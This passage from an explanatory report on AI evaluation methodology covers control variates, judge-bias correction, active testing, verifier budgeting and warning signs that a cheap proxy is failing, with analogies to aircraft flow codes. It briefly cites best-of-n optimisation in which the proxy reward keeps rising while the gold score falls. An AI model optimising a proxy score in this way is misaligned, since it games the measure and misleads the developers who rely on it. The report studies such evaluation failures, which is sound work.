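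4. If the ratio is close to 1, accept the new design and increase the radius. If the ratio is low, reduce the radius, and if drag has risen, also go back to the previous design.

Here is an invented search, with drag in counts.

| Step | Radius | Predicted reduction | Actual reduction | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | Accept, double the radius |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | −4 | −0.33 | Reject, halve the radius |
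| 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | Accept, keep the radius |

If the fast program missed a shock in step 2, the search loses one run of the slow program but doesn't continue in the wrong direction. Because the two programs agree on the slope at the current design, a small enough step must reduce the true drag unless no small change can. Under some smoothness conditions, the search therefore ends at a local optimum of the slow program. An inaccurate fast program makes the search take longer but doesn't change this guarantee.

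The guarantee covers only errors relative to the slower program. Drela's airfoil with a bump for Mach 0.74 would have passed every check, because the flow program was accurate at that speed and the mistake was testing at only one speed.

AI developers usually have no slope for the expensive evaluation, because nobody can compute how fast expert ratings change with each parameter of a language model. But developers can compare predicted and actual improvement before they continue. In the earlier example based on Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, the gold score fell from 1.0 at d = 2 to 0.75 at d = 3 while the proxy score kept rising. A batch of human ratings at each point would have shown developers that they should stop.

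### Control variates

Often the evaluator wants an average, such as an agent's success rate over many tasks, and doesn't need an accurate prediction for each one. A control variate is a cheap measurement that reduces the error of such an estimate. Let Y be the expensive result on a random task and X the cheap result on the same task. The evaluator runs both on n random tasks, then runs the cheap test alone on so many more that its overall average, m, is practically certain. If Ȳ and X̄ are the averages over the n shared tasks, the estimate is

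Ȳ − w(X̄ − m),

where w is a weight. If the n tasks happen to be easy, X̄ will probably be above m, and the correction lowers the estimate. Over many random samples X̄ − m averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. With σX and σY as the standard deviations of X and Y, and r as the correlation between them, its variance is

(σY² − 2wrσXσY + w²σX²) / n.

This variance is smallest when w = rσY/σX, where it equals σY²(1 − r²)/n. Without the proxy it would be σY²/n, so the proxy multiplies the variance by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 0.19, and 100 expensive runs give the same precision as about 526 without the proxy. With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 0.75, and the equivalent number is about 133. The reduction depends only on the correlation, so even a proxy with badly wrong values can be an excellent control variate.

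*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies this method to human comparisons of language models, with an AI judge as the cheap measurement. The method saves a fraction r² of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit on judges follows from the same formula. An evaluator can also use the formula to plan a study. For example, estimating a success rate near 50% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 625 expert labels alone, or 400 with a judge whose marks correlate at 0.6 with the experts'. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides such a sample-size calculation and notes that there is very little guidance on how much human review to keep.

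Cheap runs also cost something. Suppose one costs a fraction c of an expensive run, and the evaluator makes n expensive runs and N cheap ones, including those on the shared tasks. The variance is then

σY² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N],

and the cost, measured in expensive runs, is n + cN. The best division of the budget has r/√(c(1 − r²)) cheap runs for each expensive one. Compared with spending the whole budget on expensive runs, it multiplies the variance by

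(√(1 − r²) + r√c)².

| Correlation | Cheap runs are free | Cheap run costs 1/100 | Cheap run costs 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.25 |

At a cost ratio of 1/100, the best plan uses about 21 cheap runs per expensive run when r = 0.9, and about 6 when r = 0.5. A factor above 1 means the evaluator would do better without the proxy. o1's results on Code-Dev and the full PaperBench had a correlation of 0.48. At that correlation, a proxy saves money only if it costs less than about 7% as much as the reference. Code-Dev costs about 44% as much, so it is a poor control variate for the full benchmark.

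In *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger extend the method to several proxy models at once. These models can be of different kinds, such as simplified physics and statistical fits, and don't have to form a sequence of steadily increasing accuracy.

### When the correlation falls

The best weight depends on the correlation, which may change when new systems arrive. Suppose X and Y have equal variances and cheap runs are free. An evaluator measured a correlation of 0.9 on earlier systems and keeps w at 0.9. For a new system with correlation r, the variance is multiplied by

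1 − 2 × 0.9r + 0.9².

If r is still 0.9, this factor is 0.19. It reaches 1 when r falls to 0.45. At r = 0.2 it is 1.45, so the estimate is less precise than one made without the proxy. Lowering the weight to 0.2 would then reduce the factor to 0.96. The evaluator can estimate the new correlation from the n tasks that have both results, so this failure is easy to detect and correct if n is large enough.

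Even with the wrong weight, the estimate is right on average, as long as Ȳ, X̄ and m all come from the new system. Many shortcuts break this condition by reusing a correction from earlier systems. The estimate can then be badly biased, and more proxy runs won't reduce the bias.

### Correcting with samples from the new system

The bias-corrected estimator that Zhang and colleagues used to shorten benchmarks is a control variate. A regression predicts the new model's result on every question from the results of earlier models. The estimate of its full score is

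score on the sampled questions + (average prediction for all questions − average prediction for the sampled questions).

This is the formula above with w = 1 and the predictions as the proxy. Suppose the predictions average 50% over the full benchmark and 52% over the 50 sampled questions, but the new model gets 82% of the sample right. The estimate is 82 + (50 − 52) = 80%. The predictions are about 30 points too low, but that error cancels because it appears in both averages. The remaining 2-point difference is evidence that the sampled questions were slightly easier than the rest.

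The estimator works for a much stronger model because the 50 answers come from that model. But it saves little, because earlier models predict that model's results poorly, so r is low. On ImageNet, the estimator did better on average with 50 images than a plain random sample did with 100, but the plain sample did better for the targets least similar to the source models.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, examine what happens without such samples. A common way to correct an AI judge uses its sensitivity s, the share of true successes that it approves, and its specificity t, the share of failures that it rejects. Evaluators measure both once on hand-graded work. If the judge approves a share p of an agent's attempts, the corrected success rate is

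(p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Suppose s is 0.88 and t is 0.90 on the graded attempts. A new agent succeeds half of the time but takes more steps, and the judge approves only 60% of its successes, along with 10% of its failures. The judge then approves 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% of its attempts, and the formula gives a success rate of 0.25/0.78 = 32% instead of 50%. A worse agent with shorter attempts could easily rank above it.

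A change in s this large is plausible. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges on web tasks, in which sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of attempts but only 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest. They point out that length may not be the cause.

In the researchers' own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the standard correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points, even with the exact average error rates for the calibration data. It never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When people graded a random sample of each agent's own attempts, the bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points. A second simulation, in which the researchers corrected the judge separately for each of 48 types of attempt, defined by length, task and tool use, showed that grading more old work was a poor substitute.

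| Hand-graded calibration attempts | Share of new agent's attempts of a well-covered type | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80% | 7.7 points |

Grading a random 12% of the new agent's attempts gave an average error of about 2 points throughout.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports a similar result. One of its tests reversed all the judges' responses to a hidden quality factor on the same 8% of items. The intervals remained valid because they rely on the random choice of items for human grading, and better judges only reduce the number of human grades needed.

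The cases to check have to be chosen at random, or at least with known probabilities. Evaluators naturally prefer to check cases that look doubtful, but the judge's error rate on those cases will usually be higher than its overall rate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) treats this as a sample selection problem that the estimate has to correct. For instance, if doubtful cases are five times as likely to be checked as others, each should count one fifth as much.

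### Active testing

Active testing uses this kind of weighting so that the evaluator can favor the most informative items. A surrogate model that takes little compute estimates the size of the target model's error on each item. The evaluator draws items at random, with higher probabilities for larger expected errors, obtains their correct labels, and weights the results to undo the uneven sampling.

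Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after each batch of labels, which takes too much compute with large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated it. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the target. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion both worked for testing a Llama 2 model with 70 billion. Across four text-classification tasks, the method reduced error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling with the same number of labels.

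They also tried choosing items from the surrogate's predictions alone. The target then has to answer only the selected items, which saves computation even when the benchmark is already fully labeled.

A poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier but not biased, because the weights depend only on the known sampling probabilities. An alternative method also substitutes the surrogate's predictions for the missing labels. Berrada and colleagues preferred weighting because a crude, fixed surrogate affects the alternative's estimate much more directly.

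Their method failed in one case, on a set of film-review sentences. The large surrogate did poorly at choosing items for testing a model of the same size, and the team traced this to the dataset's many wrong labels. A likely reason is that when a label is wrong and both models confidently give the right answer, the surrogate predicts almost no error. The evaluator will then rarely draw that item, but when it does, the item has both a large recorded error and a large weight.

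An evaluator who runs active testing once can't see how much the result would vary between runs, so the team estimated this variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted results of a single run. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. The method has no theoretical guarantee, but it gives the evaluator some warning when a surrogate is working badly.

### When to pay for a verifier

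Suppose a developer wants to find the best of several systems and can test each with a weak, cheap judge or a reliable, expensive verifier. Researchers treat this as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses what to test next based on the results so far. Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Bias*, calculate an upper limit for each system's true score from the judge's results:

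upper limit = average judge score + sampling uncertainty + bound on the judge's mismatch.

Verifier results give a second upper limit, which has no mismatch term, and the method uses the lower of the two. It always tests the system with the highest upper limit. If the judge gives a system an average of 60, with a sampling uncertainty of 3 and a mismatch of at most 5, its true score is at most 68. If another system has a verified score of 72, the developer can drop the first without running the verifier on it.

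More judge scores reduce the sampling uncertainty but not a fixed mismatch, so at some point the developer has to switch to the verifier. Lu and colleagues' method is for judges that improve with use, for example because the developer keeps calibrating them. Before switching, it checks whether a few more judge scores would reduce the mismatch bound enough to justify their cost. It limits the total cost of these extra scores to that of one verifier call.

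The method assumes that the developer knows a valid bound on the mismatch in advance. If the mismatch in the example is actually 15, the system's true score could be 75. The method would then drop the best system, and the verifier would never test it again. The team's experiment with AI judges can't show how often this happens, because it used a simulated weak judge. Developers are also least likely to know the bound for a new kind of system. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* avoids this assumption by using expert audits to estimate how far the judge's scores differ from verified results, and continuing to monitor the difference.

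### Comparing warning signs

An evaluator who can't run regular checks needs another way to tell when a proxy is failing. The main options differ in the resources they require and the failures they can miss.

| Warning sign | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The output breaks an assumption of the proxy | Almost none | Effects that the assumption doesn't cover |
| The new system differs from those used for calibration | Low | A sharp change close to the calibration data |
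| Several proxies disagree | Moderate | Errors that all of them share |
| The expensive test disagrees on a sample | High | Small or rare errors, and faults in the reference |

Checking a panel code's strongest suction against the critical pressure coefficient is one way to look for the first sign. AI evaluators can make a few similar checks, such as looking for a perfect score on a shortened benchmark or a regression prediction at the top of its possible range. These checks are worth making, but they mostly detect scores that have reached the limit of their scale. They wouldn't reveal that a judge has started to miss successes in long attempts.

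Distance from the calibration data is a useful sign of failure only if the evaluator measures the right kind of distance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tests possible explanations for the errors of BenchPress, a program that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. Errors rose when the researchers removed other models with very similar results, or trained the program only on old models. Removing models from the same company, or benchmarks on the same topic, had no clear effect. Similar results therefore seem to matter more than a shared company or topic, but an evaluator needs some of the new model's results to measure that similarity.

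Even the right measure of distance doesn't show where a regime ends. For the NACA 0012, the effects that a panel code omits change little between Mach 0.2 and 0.6, but the much smaller increase from 0.7 to 0.85 produces a strong shock.

Disagreement between proxies is most useful for detecting failure when the proxies make different mistakes. The turbulence models in Raj's drone example gave conflicting results once the flow separated, which was a clear warning. AI judges are often less independent. In the analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, the errors of the web-task judges were strongly related even among attempts of similar length, and two of the three judges used the same underlying model. Adding more votes from one judge doesn't help either. If a judge recognises only 40% of the successes in long attempts, taking the majority of three independent votes lowers that to about 35%.

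*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) gives a physical example of a shared blind spot. It proposes an automated laboratory that estimates a metal's tensile strength from a quick hardness test and makes the expensive measurement only when the estimate is uncertain. Within one family of alloys, hardness and strength usually change together. But hidden pores can make a part break early, and a hardness test doesn't detect them because it only presses on the surface. Two programs that both rely on hardness could therefore agree closely on the wrong strength. The proposal has no results yet, so it is unclear how well its uncertainty estimates would work.

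BenchPress combines these signs. The table shows the median error when the researchers kept only the predictions they trusted most, based on both disagreement between predictors and the amount of similar data.

| Predictions kept | Median error |
|---|---|
| All | 4.6 points |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.1 points |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.5 points |
| Most trusted 20% | 1.8 points |

Combining the two signs worked better than using either alone. A developer could accept the most trusted predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest. However, the hidden scores came from the same collection of models as the known scores, so the result is stronger evidence about ordinary errors than about errors on a new kind of model.

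In a harder test, the researchers predicted the scores of 27 models using only data on models released earlier and a few known scores for each new model. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures count each known score as an error of zero, which exaggerates the improvement, but they are consistent with the other evidence that results from the new system are especially valuable.

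### How many spot checks to make

The number of reference checks needed to detect a proxy's failure depends on the size of the failure. Suppose the gap between proxy and reference normally varies from system to system with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a new regime shifts the average gap by 8 points, four checks will usually reveal it, because their average has a standard error of 2 points. A shift of 2 points equals two standard errors only after 16 checks. Rare failures are harder to find. If 20 random checks all agree with the proxy, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

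Evaluators also tend to look at the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because each look is another chance for noise to make the interval miss the true value. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits with a check after every attempt, up to 3,000 attempts. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%, but they were wider, so evaluators who use them need more expert grades to reach a firm conclusion.

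### From algorithm to trusted code

Boeing had to decide when engineers could rely on a new flow program without checking every result. The Boeing history by Johnson, Tinoco and Yu divides the process into five phases:

1. Researchers develop an algorithm that can solve the basic problem.
2. They demonstrate it on a few realistic cases.
3. Developers turn it into a practical tool that engineers can use on real aircraft.
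4. Engineers learn to use it effectively in their design work.
5. The program becomes a mature part of routine design.

Many projects end during the second phase, with a paper that shows an impressive result. The program can still surprise its users then, so designers and managers won't base an important decision on it alone until well into the third phase. Much of the later work goes into learning which shapes, meshes and conditions give trustworthy answers, which people can't learn from the original algorithm.

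By this standard, most of the AI methods in this section are in the second phase. Their developers have tested them on stored results or in simulations, and there is little public record of how they perform when companies use them to make decisions. Boeing's engineers also had more time to gain experience with each program, because they used FLO22 and A488 through several aircraft projects, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months. An AI evaluation method can still mature if it includes new samples from the expensive evaluation for every model, but a fixed table of corrections probably can't, because the models it describes will soon be replaced.

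### What known equations add

Panel codes are derived from known equations, so engineers can often use a code's output to estimate the size of a term it leaves out. The estimate can warn them of an error before anyone pays for a wind-tunnel test.

AI evaluators can sometimes list what a proxy omits, but no equation relates those omissions to the score. An agent's Code-Dev result doesn't show how many points the agent would lose when its code is run, so evaluators have to measure the loss.

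The contrast has exceptions. Engineers used full-potential programs for years before a computation showed that the equation could have three solutions for one wing section. They also find many failures of turbulence models by comparing the models' predictions with measurements, much as AI evaluators do with judges.

AI evaluation also has formulas for random samples, control variates and weighted audits that hold whether or not anyone understands how the model works, provided that the samples come from the system and tasks in question. An evaluator can use them to measure a proxy's failure with a known margin of error, but not to predict where the proxy will fail.

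A correction based on 1970s wind-tunnel tests of a wing still applies to that wing at the same flight conditions, but an AI judge's error rates can change with the next agent it grades, even if the judge and the tasks stay the same. Expensive samples are therefore more important in AI than in aerodynamics, and evaluators need to collect them more often.
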